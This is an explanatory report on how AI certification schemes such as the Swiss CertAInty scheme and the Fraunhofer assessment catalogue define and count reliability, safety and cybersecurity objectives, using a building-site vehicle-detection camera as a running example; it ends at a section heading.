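# Safety, security and reliability objectives in the certification of AI systems

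## Certification and the three kinds of objective

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. Certification of AI systems is new. Buyers and regulators have reason to want it, because much of what matters about an AI system cannot be seen from outside. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI Certification* that outsiders cannot find out how secure a system is, or how extensively its developer tested it, without inside information.

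"Trustworthy" is too vague to check, so the people who write certification criteria break it into objectives. Each objective states what the applicant must achieve or show, but not how. Many of the technical objectives concern reliability, safety or cybersecurity, and their numbers can be very uneven. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues (2024) count 36 objectives for reliability, 2 for safety and 5 for cybersecurity in their Swiss scheme. A camera system that detects vehicles on a building site and guides a driverless machine around them can illustrate what the three terms mean.

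### Who does what

A certification scheme is the set of rules, objectives and procedures under which an assessor issues a certificate. Standards bodies, governments, research institutes and certification companies all write schemes. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the company CertX developed CertAInty, a Swiss scheme that CertX already uses to assess AI products, according to ZHAW's *Developing a framework for certifying AI systems*. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, expects ISO/IEC 42007, an international standard that will guide scheme writers, in late 2027.

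The camera's manufacturer would be the applicant, the party that controls the object and wants the certificate. An assessor examines the evidence, and a certifier, often the same company as the assessor, makes the decision and signs. Cihon and colleagues add the audience, the people the certificate should inform. Here the audience would include the contractor who buys the camera and perhaps the contractor's insurer.

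Assessors carry out conformity assessment, which checks whether an object meets stated requirements. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, who work at DAkkS, classify it by who does the checking: the provider (first party), a customer or other user (second party) or an independent body (third party). In accreditation, an authority attests that an assessment body is competent and impartial. Kuch and Kirmes read the international standards as allowing only accredited third parties to certify. Others use "certification" more loosely. Cihon and colleagues accept the term "self-certification" but warn of the conflict of interest, and in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took their own facial emotion recognition system through a complete self-certification cycle. Anyone who reads that a system "has certification" therefore needs to find out who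 checked it. In Britain, it may well not have been a third party. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the country's AI assurance market at more than 524 companies, with independent third parties making up a relatively small portion of it.

A certificate is a short document that typically names the holder, the object, the scheme or standard, the scope and the period of validity. It attests that an assessor found the listed criteria met on a certain date, not that the camera will never miss an excavator. Even this limited claim can mislead. The object may not meet the criteria, for instance because the assessor relied on the applicant's own paperwork, which Cihon and colleagues call symbol-substance decoupling. Or the object may meet every criterion, but the criteria do not serve the purpose, which is means-ends decoupling.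 An example would be a camera that passes a long list of daylight tests and is then used through a Norwegian winter, a mismatch that even honest auditing would not reveal.

### Product, process and management system

AI certificates can cover different things. A product certificate covers the system itself, which means that someone outside the company has at least examined it. For TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* certificate, for example, assessors audit documents and interview staff, then inspect the machine-learning components and their protection against manipulation. They return for a yearly monitoring audit and recertify the system after three years.

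A process certificate covers how a company collects images and trains, tests and maintains its models. Cihon and colleagues found in 2021 that AI certification had focused on systems, individuals and organisations and left out process management. The French metrology laboratory LNE has since offered a "Certification of Processes for AI". A good process makes a good detector more likely, but two detectors from the same process can still differ a great deal, for example if one was trained on far fewer pictures of mobile cranes.

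Management-system certification assesses how an organisation manages its AI work rather than a particular product. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system, which is roughly the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. Its official scope covers organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services (ISO/IEC, 2023). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certifiers on audit time, surveillance, recertification and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates (ISO/IEC, 2025). According to *The first internationally recognized AI management system*, by the certifier DQS, an organisation must pass a two-stage audit, then undergoes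 periodic surveillance audits and is reassessed every three years.

Kuch and Kirmes call management-system certification the "only trust anchor available" for complex models such as deep neural networks. They argue that there is no agreed measure of robustness for such models and no agreed threshold at which a model counts as robust, so an assessor cannot test the model directly in a way that another laboratory could reproduce. An assessor can still establish whether the organisation monitors where the model runs, what goes in and what comes out. Calling certification the only trust anchor is too strong if it means that the certificate can replace a test, and Kuch and Kirmes themselves write only of filling the gap indirectly and to a certain extent. The certificate is evidence that someone at the camera company has the job of noticing missed excavators, but it does not measure how many the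 camera misses.

### From law to evidence

Several layers separate a legal duty from a measured number. The top layer is a law, in Europe the AI Act of 2024, which states its requirements in general terms. The next layer is standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives a presumption of conformity once the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Anyone who follows it then counts as meeting the corresponding part of the law unless someone shows otherwise. Autischer and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, the harmonised standards for the AI Act were not fully available and assessment catalogues could not replace them.

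Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues derived objectives from 38 regulations, standards and guidance documents. For each objective, they listed means of compliance, which are accepted ways of showing that an applicant meets it. A means of compliance can be a required process, a required document, or a technical method that must be applied to the model, and each produces evidence. Many schemes also use an assurance level, a grade that sets how much evidence the assessor demands, usually based on how severe a failure would be.

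The building-site camera is a hypothetical product that Billeter, Brunner and colleagues (2024) use as a worked example in *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*. They trained YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf object detector, on 12,963 public images showing seven types of construction vehicle. One objective in their scheme is that the applicant should define metrics for performance and reliability in the regular case. To comply, the applicant picks suitable metrics for each task, states the expected performance and justifies the choice. Their metrics for the camera included precision, the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of the vehicles present that it finds. They set a target of more than 90% precision averaged over the classes, which they say is arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate the workflow, not build a good detector.

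For excavators, the test gave a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.85, so the detector missed about 15 in every 100. The average precision over the seven classes was 0.87, slightly below the target, which the model had reached on the validation images used during training. The wording of the target is a more serious problem, because missing an excavator does not lower precision. An applicant could define a metric, set a target and meet it without showing anything about the failure most likely to kill someone. An assessor should catch this when reviewing the required justification, but whether that happens depends more on the assessor than on the wording of the objective.

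Another objective concerns the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Billeter and colleagues simulated fog, snow, rain, sand and dust at five strengths each, along with camera faults such as blur and noise. Performance dropped markedly, and dropped most when they combined disturbances. They had not yet set an acceptable limit for this drop, and without one an assessor cannot judge whether the system meets the objective.

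### Reliability, safety and cybersecurity

Reliability is consistent performance of the intended function under stated conditions. If a camera misses an excavator in fog, that is a reliability failure only if the camera's operational design domain includes fog. If the manufacturer excluded fog, the site manager becomes responsible for stopping work when fog comes in. A manufacturer can therefore improve the camera's reliability figure by narrowing its domain.

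Safety means that the risk of harm to people, property and the environment stays acceptably low. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide on safety for standards writers, defines it as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm and its severity. Suppose the camera detects every vehicle correctly but the machine it guides brakes too late. The machine is unsafe even though every part may perform as specified, because the engineers did not account for how far it slides on wet clay when loaded.

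Cybersecurity is the protection of a system and its data against deliberate unauthorised access, change or disruption. For example, an attacker might paint a pattern on a truck so that a camera no longer registers it, even in good weather and with every component working. Because an attacker causes such a failure deliberately, security analysis starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack and with what access, means and aims.

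None of these properties implies another. Three variants of the building site are enough to show it, each lacking exactly one of them.

| Variant of the building site | Reliable? | Safe? | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses excavators in fog, but the machine halts whenever visibility drops; no attacker can get at the system | No | Yes | Yes |
| The camera detects every vehicle, but the machine brakes too late; no attacker can get at the system | Yes | No | Yes |
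| The camera works in all stated weather, but a painted pattern defeats it; a separate radar stops the machine in time | Yes | Yes | No |

The three kinds of objective are logically independent, but they interact in practice. Ordinary technical Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and Zhao (2026) argues for separate words in *此安全非彼安全*. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have a countermeasure for every hazard they identified. An attacker bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs one that shifts the perception thresholds. The safety argument then fails, even if the makers analysed every hazard correctly. Reviewers who consider only hazards would not ask for the evidence needed here, such as proof that the signature check holds. Zhao concludes that engineers should keep the two kinds of analysis separate and then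 study where they interact, which seems right.

Robustness, the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions are disturbed by accident or on purpose, overlaps with both reliability and security. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner et al., 2024) treats robustness as part of reliability and explicitly includes intentional attacks among the disturbances, along with sensor noise and bad weather. Under that definition, the painted pattern is a reliability problem as well as a security one. A scheme with a low count under "cybersecurity" may therefore still cover attacks.

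*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, covers deliberate attacks on machine learning, but not ordinary inaccuracy or conventional hacking of the platform a model runs on. Three of the attacks it describes matter most here. An evasion attack uses an adversarial input, which someone has altered on purpose to make a trained model give a wrong output, as with the painted truck. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns, for instance by adding mislabelled images of excavators to a public image collection. Model extraction is using access to a model, often just the ability to send it queries, to obtain information about its design or parameters.

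### What a clean test run is worth

Much of the evidence for reliability is statistical. If a detector fails on each input with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is the value of *p* at which this chance equals 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.001. If the true failure probability were that high or higher, a run of 3,000 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Showing that the failure probability is below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure.

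*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses reactor shutdown software whose operator wanted to show a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand. Showing this at 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If one demand fails, the total rises to 6,636. Repairing the fault and rerunning the original test is not always cautious, and if a regulator allows unlimited reruns, even a bad system will eventually pass. In the paper's analysis, a failure on the 1,000th demand should be followed by 5,635 further demands without a failure, because an early failure is evidence that the software as a whole is less reliable.

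These conditions are hard to meet for the camera. Billeter and colleagues held back 5% of their images for the final test, which comes to roughly 190 excavators. Even if the detector had found every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 1.6%. It is also doubtful that the images are independent trials, since 3,000 frames from one foggy morning are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. The reactor operator had a simulator that all parties accepted as producing demands "statistically representative" of real ones, but few people who test image recognition have anything like it.

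The bound applies in use only if the inputs there come from the same distribution as the test inputs, because only then does the failure rate in testing estimate the failure rate in use. An attacker breaks this condition by searching for inputs on which the detector fails, so a failure that would occur by chance once in a million images can happen every time the attacker wants it. Security evaluators therefore often use attack potential instead, a score for the effort an attack needs, based on the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it takes.

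## The Swiss CertAInty scheme: 36 reliability, 2 safety and 5 cybersecurity objectives

CertAInty came out of a research project that ran from November 2022 to December 2024. ZHAW's project record, *certAInty*, lists a budget of CHF 753,657, part of which was paid by the Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse. ZHAW contributed researchers in machine learning and applied mathematics, and CertX contributed certification expertise. SGS (2024), the Swiss testing and inspection group that bought CertX as the project ended, describes the company as a ten-person specialist in cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and functional safety. Functional safety deals with control systems that could hurt someone if they malfunction. A lack of expertise therefore probably does not explain why the scheme has only two safety and five cybersecurity objectives.

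### From 38 documents to a list of objectives

The AI Act was still a proposal in 2022 and many technical standards were drafts when the team started, so Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues based their work on 38 documents chosen for relevance. These include EU legislation, standards from ISO/IEC and the engineers' association IEEE, a German standardisation roadmap, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency and a test catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute. Billeter and colleagues describe the procedure as iterative. The team drafted objectives that would satisfy EU legislation, attached means of compliance to them, and then looked for technical methods to implement those means, testing and refining throughout.

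The search for methods is new. According to Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, regulations and standards do not clearly specify which methods and metrics to use. The team collected 95 methods and more than 55 metrics for reliability, then chose 50 methods and 35 metrics to try out, based on relevance, running time, computing power and how much information about the model each one needs. The same paper also gives 95 as the total for transparency, reliability, safety and security. The two figures cannot both be exact, because the scheme also uses methods that explain a model's decisions. The paper gives no separate figure for security.

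EU guidance puts much of this under one heading, shown as a single "Robustness & Safety" box in Denzel and colleagues' diagram of the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues divided robustness into reliability, safety and security "to enable more precise tracking of objectives". This division is for record-keeping and does not rest on any theory of how the three properties differ. It suits Jira, the project management program in which they keep the scheme. Each objective is a Jira entry with its means of compliance, one main category, room for additional categories, a lifecycle phase, a risk level, references and an approval status.

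For each customer, the certifier copies this master list and uses the parts that apply. A project poster by Denzel, Forster and colleagues, *certAInty*, shows the steps from the generic scheme to the relevant objectives, then to the compliance assessment and the certificate. The applicant first rates the system as minimal, limited or high risk, and the certifier checks the rating. The rating determines how rigorous the evaluation is. Because only the relevant objectives apply, some applicants may face fewer than 36 reliability objectives.

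Reliability had far more objectives than safety and security even before the team split those two into separate dimensions. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber et al., 2023) followed the Fraunhofer catalogue and treated safety and security as one dimension. It gave them a single paragraph, with definitions but no numbered objectives. Reliability already had eight objectives, covering the regular case, robustness and uncertainty.

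### The counts

Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues give the number of objectives and means of compliance for each part of the updated scheme. The shares and ratios below are calculated from their figures.

| Key aspect | Objectives | Share of objectives | Means of compliance | Share of means | Means per objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 3.6% | 14 | 5.4% | 2.8 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 44.6% | 65 | 25.0% | 1.0 |
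| Transparency | 29 | 20.9% | 53 | 20.4% | 1.8 |
| Reliability | 36 | 25.9% | 105 | 40.4% | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2 | 1.4% | 6 | 2.3% | 3.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 3.6% | 17 | 6.5% | 3.4 |
| Total | 139 | 100% | 260 | 100% | 1.9 |

Human oversight has the most objectives, but almost every one of them has a single means of compliance. The team evidently divided those objectives more finely than the rest. If the others were divided as finely, the 17 means under cybersecurity would make about 16 objectives, but reliability would also grow, to about 100, so the uneven division does not explain the gap between the two. Reliability has roughly 7 times as many objectives as cybersecurity and 6 times as many means. It has about 18 times as many of each as safety.

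The update nearly doubled the scheme's objectives, from 73 to 139, but barely changed the number of means, from 256 to 260. The first version covered only transparency, with 29 objectives and 100 means, and reliability, with 44 objectives and 156 means. In the update, transparency kept its 29 objectives but lost 47 means, and reliability lost 8 objectives and 51 means, about a third of its means.

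Some of the means that reliability lost may have moved to the new groups, but not all of them, because the general, safety and cybersecurity groups have only 37 means between them, 14 fewer than reliability lost. Merging duplicates is a plausible explanation for the rest, but the papers do not give one. Denzel and colleagues, writing in the same year about the same 38 documents, count more than 230 objectives and about 250 means in the scheme. Since the total can be 139 or 230 depending on the draft, it is a poor measure of how demanding the scheme is.

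Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues say they began with reliability and transparency because technical implementations in those areas were easier to automate. They built a software pipeline, usable by developers and certifiers, that reruns its tests whenever someone changes the model's code or the data. Such a pipeline is well suited to measuring accuracy on noisy images, but testing whether a site manager can stop a machine in time is much harder to do that way.

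This explains why reliability had a head start, but not why safety and cybersecurity ended up with so few objectives. Human oversight also came late, and the same paper calls it hard to automate and short of established metrics, yet it has 62 objectives. The partners may have left most of the safety and security work to the functional safety and information security standards that CertX already used. That would be sensible, but the papers do not mention such a plan.

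### How reliability breaks down

The scheme starts from the operational design domain and sorts a system's inputs by how far they stray from normal operation. In the regular case, disturbances are small and the system should cope without trouble. In the robustness case, they are large but still to be expected. Out-of-domain inputs fall outside the application, where the main hope is to notice the problem before acting on a wrong output. For the building-site camera, a little sensor noise would be regular, heavy snowfall would belong to the robustness case, and images would be out of domain if a knock left the lens pointing at the sky.

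Uncertainty estimation is a fourth area that cuts across the others. It asks whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Here Billeter and colleagues want applicants to choose and apply suitable metrics, estimate how uncertain the model is and develop countermeasures. For the other three areas, they assign the actions as follows:

| Action | Regular case | Robustness case | Out-of-domain case |
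|---|---|---|---|
| Data coverage assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data augmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance metrics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss metrics | Yes | No | No |
| Catching errors at the input | No | No | Yes |
| Vulnerability assessment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common perturbations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental perturbations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial attacks | No | Yes | Yes |
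| Generalisation to new inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigation of errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Data coverage assessment checks whether the images represent the conditions of use. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as darker or rotated ones. Loss metrics track the model's error during training, and a vulnerability assessment systematically searches for weaknesses. Common perturbations, such as noise and blur, come mostly from the camera, and environmental perturbations come from weather and light.

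The three cases contain 26 actions in total but only 11 different ones, since most recur from case to case. This repetition is one way reliability can reach 36 objectives without covering 36 separate subjects. The repeated objectives are still useful, because a detector that handles light rain may fail in heavy rain and needs both tests. Reliability also includes steps that belong to no single column, such as evaluating the model's architecture, the reproducibility of results and regular reassessment.

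### Where the attacker went

Adversarial attacks fall under two of the three cases in the table, and therefore under reliability. The team intended this, since its definition of reliability includes deliberate attacks. Billeter and colleagues planned four dimensions: reliability, transparency, safety, and autonomy and control. They planned no separate dimension for security. ZHAW named the same four when it announced the finished framework.

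Billeter and colleagues list the fast gradient sign method among their methods for reliability. It calculates how the model's error depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The resulting image can look unchanged to a person but still cause the model to make a mistake.

Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues describe cybersecurity as covering access controls, the integrity of the data and the model, availability during an attack, and adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs altered to deceive it. Altering images to see how often the detector fails is therefore reliability work, while training the detector on those images is security work. The distinction is not sharp, because Billeter and colleagues say, under reliability, that such examples help the system withstand malicious input.

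Sorting by size of disturbance also makes adversarial attacks hard to place. The regular case covers small disturbances, and its column omits adversarial attacks, yet many attacks are small by design. An image taken in good light and changed imperceptibly is a regular input by size. It differs from other regular inputs because someone searched for the change, which a scale from light to heavy disturbance does not capture. An assessor who took the columns literally could accept a regular-case evaluation with no attacks in it and look for attacks only in images already degraded by the weather. A competent assessor would not do this, but the table does not prevent it.

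The figures 36 and 5 mostly reflect how the team categorised the objectives. The published counts probably go by main category, because they add up without overlaps. If so, an objective on adversarial attacks with "reliability" as its main category and "security" as an additional one counts only towards the 36. If the team had swapped the two categories for five such objectives, the figures would be 31 and 10, but applicants would have the same amount of work to do.

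The small number of safety objectives has a similar weakness. Brunner and colleagues classed restricting a system's autonomy when it leaves its normal state as a safety task, but a year later Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues described it under human oversight. The scheme also requires a risk analysis of the whole system at the start, which a safety engineer would consider a large part of safety work. The scheme may well require a reasonable amount of safety work, even though only two objectives have that label.

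The papers print only a few of the objectives. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues give one on performance metrics and one on explanations, Billeter and colleagues give two on reliability, and Denzel and colleagues give three each on reliability and transparency. Neither these papers nor the later project poster prints a safety or cybersecurity objective, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two safety objectives are broad, such as a demand for a full hazard analysis, or narrow. A buyer also cannot tell from the counts how hard someone tried to fool a certified model.

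### The construction-site example, step by step

The building-site camera is the most complete published example of applying the scheme. The researchers acted as both applicant and assessor, which is fine for a demonstration but means that nobody had a reason to dispute their choices.

They took their images from three public collections in Roboflow 100, a crowdsourced set of image-recognition tasks, and used 85% for training, 10% for validation and the rest for the final test. The first objective calls for performance metrics. For object detection, choosing them begins with deciding when a detected box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union:

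IoU = area shared by the predicted and true boxes ÷ total area the two boxes cover

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the boxes do not overlap. Billeter and colleagues chose precision, recall and two versions of average precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it also reflects missed objects. In mAP@50, a box counts as correct when its IoU is at least 0.5. The stricter mAP@50-95 averages the results over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

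The means of compliance also include a stated goal and a justification of the metrics. The researchers recommend the average-precision scores because these count false alarms as well as misses, yet they set their only numerical goal, the 90% mentioned earlier, on plain precision. They trained YOLOv5 with mostly default settings for almost 100 rounds, until its precision on the validation images passed the goal. Stopping at that moment tends to flatter the validation score, which helps explain why the model fell short on the test images. The results by class, with the total number of vehicles in the data, were:

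| Class | Vehicles in the data | Precision | Recall | mAP@50, as printed | mAP@50-95, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dump truck | 3,470 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loader | 2,799 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Excavator | 3,793 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Roller | 2,843 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Mobile crane | 456 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Bulldozer | 918 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
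| Grader | 787 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Weighted by how common each class is, the detector missed about 18 of every 100 vehicles. An average over the seven classes hides the poor result for dump trucks and the uncertain one for mobile cranes. The detector missed 38 of every 100 dump trucks, a much worse result than for excavators. A shortage of examples doesn't explain this, because dump trucks are the second most common class and the detector did very well on the much rarer bulldozers and graders. The test set would have had only about 23 mobile cranes, so their recall of 0.59 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, even if each crane counts as an independent trial.

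The last two columns contain a mistake. Requiring a closer overlap can only turn correct detections into wrong ones, so the stricter score should never be the higher of the two. In the printed results, it is higher for six of the seven classes. Swapping the two sets of scores would fix those six but make the scores for rollers wrong, so swapped labels alone do not explain the mistake. The mistake does not affect the verdict on the goal, which depended on precision. A person who understands the metrics will spot this kind of mistake, but a check for whether the applicant has "defined metrics" and "reported results" will miss it.

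The second objective requires the applicant to formalise the coverage of the application boundary, quantify it if possible, and set target ranges for it. The researchers listed the conditions under which the camera should work and matched each with a simulated disturbance. Another copy of the same paper, Billeter (2024), *Certification scheme for AI based systems*, gives the ranges: camera tilt of up to 10 degrees either way, contrast of 0.8 to 1.2 times the original, and motion blur of 5 to 20 pixels.

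This is a good way to make an operational design domain testable, because every disturbance corresponds to a named condition and has a stated limit. The results are much less precise, since the paper gives no figures for how far performance fell under each disturbance. The researchers also left out adversarial attacks, which belong to the reliability dimension and which they say a complete evaluation would include.

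### Figures for a disturbed model

Denzel and colleagues do report such figures for another system, a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into diagnostic categories such as melanoma. They trained it on a public collection of 25,331 images. The relevant objective was to verify the model within its operational design domain. The means of compliance for this objective call for tests on ideal data, noisy inputs, edge cases and combined effects. The researchers added random noise, like that from a camera's electronics, and varied the brightness. At each level, they ran 1,000 simulations on every test image.

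| Disturbance | Mean accuracy, with 95% interval | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 0.713 ± 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Strong noise | 0.697 ± 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mild brightness change | 0.726 ± 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Strong brightness change | 0.711 ± 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Both, mild | 0.691 ± 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Both, strong | 0.675 ± 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. The Brier score measures the accuracy of its stated probabilities, and zero is best for both. Mean accuracy falls by only five percentage points between the mildest and the harshest row, but the interval around it becomes five times as wide. In the last row it runs from about 0.33 to 1.03. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a symmetrical interval is clearly a poor fit there. The model's confidence is also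 off by 21 percentage points on average, which matters to a doctor who uses that confidence to decide whether to take a second look.

An assessor might pass the model on the means alone but probably would not after seeing the intervals. Under the objective, the decision depends on the applicant's performance goals, and the paper gives no numerical goal for this model. Both disturbances are also random, so they show how the classifier performs on average under noise and poor light. They don't show how it performs against an attacker, who would look for a particular change that makes it classify a melanoma as a harmless mole.

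### CertX and the scheme since 2024

The project poster by Denzel and colleagues adds autonomous driving to the medical and construction cases. It also lists data governance and fairness, which were still only planned in 2024, among the properties the scheme can assess. It gives no new counts of objectives.

All the published examples concern computer vision. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues expected large language models to need new requirements, means of compliance and methods, because their behaviour depends on context and is sometimes unpredictable. According to SGS's *CertX Selected for the EU’s EUR 7.3 Million RobustifAI Project* (2025), CertX has since become the primary assessment provider in a separate three-year project on the robustness of generative AI, with 18 partners and trials in cars, service robots and cybersecurity.

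CertX is also automating some of the assessor's work. In July 2026, SGS (2026) presented a system that the two companies use to turn regulations and standards into machine-readable requirements. AI then helps to match an applicant's documents to those requirements and to find gaps and contradictions, while human experts make the final decision. SGS reports substantial time savings in controlled scenarios but gives no figures. The system does more than keep objectives in Jira, and it should help most with requirements that a document can satisfy, because noticing that a test report is missing is easier to automate than judging whether the right tests were run.

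On its service page, *Data & Artificial Intelligence*, SGS offers AI assessments "powered by CertX" and ties them to several ISO/IEC standards, the AI Act and NIST's risk framework, but does not mention CertAInty. A customer who wants an assessment against the scheme's 36 reliability, 2 safety and 5 cybersecurity objectives would have to ask for CertAInty by name and ask which version is in use.

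## The Fraunhofer catalogue: safety and security in one dimension

One of the 38 documents behind the Swiss scheme is the AI Assessment Catalogue of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for data analysis and AI. The institute published it in German in 2021. The English version, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), is for developers who want to make a machine-learning application trustworthy and assessors who want to check whether one is. An assessor could use the catalogue as the technical part of a certification scheme, but it is not a scheme by itself because it has no rules for issuing certificates.

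The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It combines safety and security, which the Swiss team later separated. The German original (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2021) calls the combined dimension *Sicherheit*, which means both, as *anquan* does in Chinese. The language may have made the merger easier, but combining them also makes sense as engineering, because most of the measures in this dimension concern the system around the model.

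### From possible damage to a verdict

An assessment starts with a protection requirements analysis, which Poretschkin and colleagues took from the IT security method of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. The applicant rates each dimension low, medium or high according to the damage a malfunction could do. For safety and security, a program that composes music rates low, a system that moves goods around a warehouse rates medium, and one that detects people for a driverless car rates high. The applicant can normally skip a dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because if wrong outputs did no damage, a program that produced random outputs would do just as well. The building-site camera would rate high in both dimensions, since a mistake could injure someone.

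Each dimension consists of risk areas. In each area, the applicant analyses the risks, sets objectives, turns them into criteria that someone else can check, and documents the measures taken. The terms do not match the Swiss ones exactly. Here the applicant writes the objectives, and the catalogue's numbered criteria state what the applicant has to define. The criteria are therefore closest to the Swiss objectives, and the measures are closest to the means of compliance. A measure can call for a document, a test, a process or a combination. Applicants do not have to take every measure listed, as long as the ones they take reduce the risk enough.

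Poretschkin and colleagues set no numerical limits, because a limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. They give the example of machine translation, for which a German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures similarity to a human translation. The camera's manufacturer would have to propose and defend its own limit.

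The assessment ends by rating the remaining risk in each dimension as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. A single unacceptable risk rules out a positive verdict, and an application with only negligible risks passes. If some risks are acceptable and none is unacceptable, the applicant must show that the acceptable risks are hard to avoid because reducing them would make another dimension worse, and should fail otherwise. For example, publishing details of a model makes it more transparent but also helps attackers. The rule is strict, but the applicant also proposes where "negligible" ends, so much depends on how rigorously the assessor challenges that proposal.

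### The component and the system around it

Poretschkin and colleagues divide an AI application into two parts. The AI component is the model plus the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The embedding is everything around the component that makes it usable, such as the software that activates it, the interface, and modules that monitor it for failures. In the building-site camera, the object detector belongs to the component, and a module that halts the machine when the picture goes black belongs to the embedding.

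Reliability covers failures that originate in the component, including wrong outputs on ordinary images, sensitivity to noise, adversarial inputs and drift. Drift can occur because the world changes, such as when a new type of vehicle arrives on site, or because a model that keeps learning in use gets worse. The safety and security dimension covers the component's embedding, and its measures matter most where work on the component "cannot guarantee total mitigation of risks".

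Two of the catalogue's examples show which problems belong to the AI component and which to its embedding. The embedding should deal with a broken camera, because ordinary software can count dead pixels and raise an alarm. The component needs its own way of detecting that someone is talking to a voice assistant in the wrong language, since ordinary software usually cannot detect this. The embedding is still responsible for what happens after the detection, such as handing control to a person.

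The counts in this table come from the catalogue's numbered entries.

| Dimension | Risk area | Subject | Criteria | Measures | Measures that call for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Standard cases | Errors on regular inputs | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Reliability | Robustness | Disturbed or manipulated inputs that the component should still handle | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Reliability | Intercepting errors at model level | Inputs that the component cannot be expected to handle | 3 | 8 | 4 |
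| Reliability | Uncertainty estimation | Whether stated confidence is realistic | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Reliability | Control of dynamics | Drift | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Safety and security | Functional safety | Injury or damage after a malfunction | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Safety and security | Integrity and availability | Tampering and loss of service | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Safety and security | Control of dynamics | New threats and ageing safeguards | 1 | 3 | 0 |

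The Fraunhofer catalogue has 11 criteria and 31 measures for reliability, and 10 criteria and 32 measures for safety and security. The two are far more evenly balanced than in the Swiss catalogue, mainly because the Fraunhofer catalogue has six criteria for functional safety.

The criteria also differ in form. One robustness criterion begins "Target intervals are defined for the specified mathematical-statistical metrics". The applicant must set such an interval for each type of disturbance, for instance a recall of at least 0.9 in heavy rain, and an assessor can compare it with a test result. An integrity criterion requires the applicant to record "for which group of people", "how often" and "for what reason" access to data should be possible. The assessor cannot measure whether this record is right, and has to judge whether the people listed need the access and whether the system keeps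 everyone else out. For functional safety, the applicant lists the faults that the embedding should catch, and each "must be covered by at least one mitigation strategy". An assessor can see from the list whether a strategy is missing, but needs a test to check that it works.

The catalogue covers only risks specific to AI, so its idea of safety is narrower than the ordinary one. Poretschkin and colleagues mention a car that detects a pedestrian correctly but cannot brake in time, and they place this outside functional safety because the AI did not malfunction. The building-site machine that slides on wet clay would be excluded for the same reason. A positive verdict on safety and security would therefore not mean that the machine is safe for people nearby, and someone would still have to assess its brakes under the usual machinery standards.

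### One painted truck, two sets of documents

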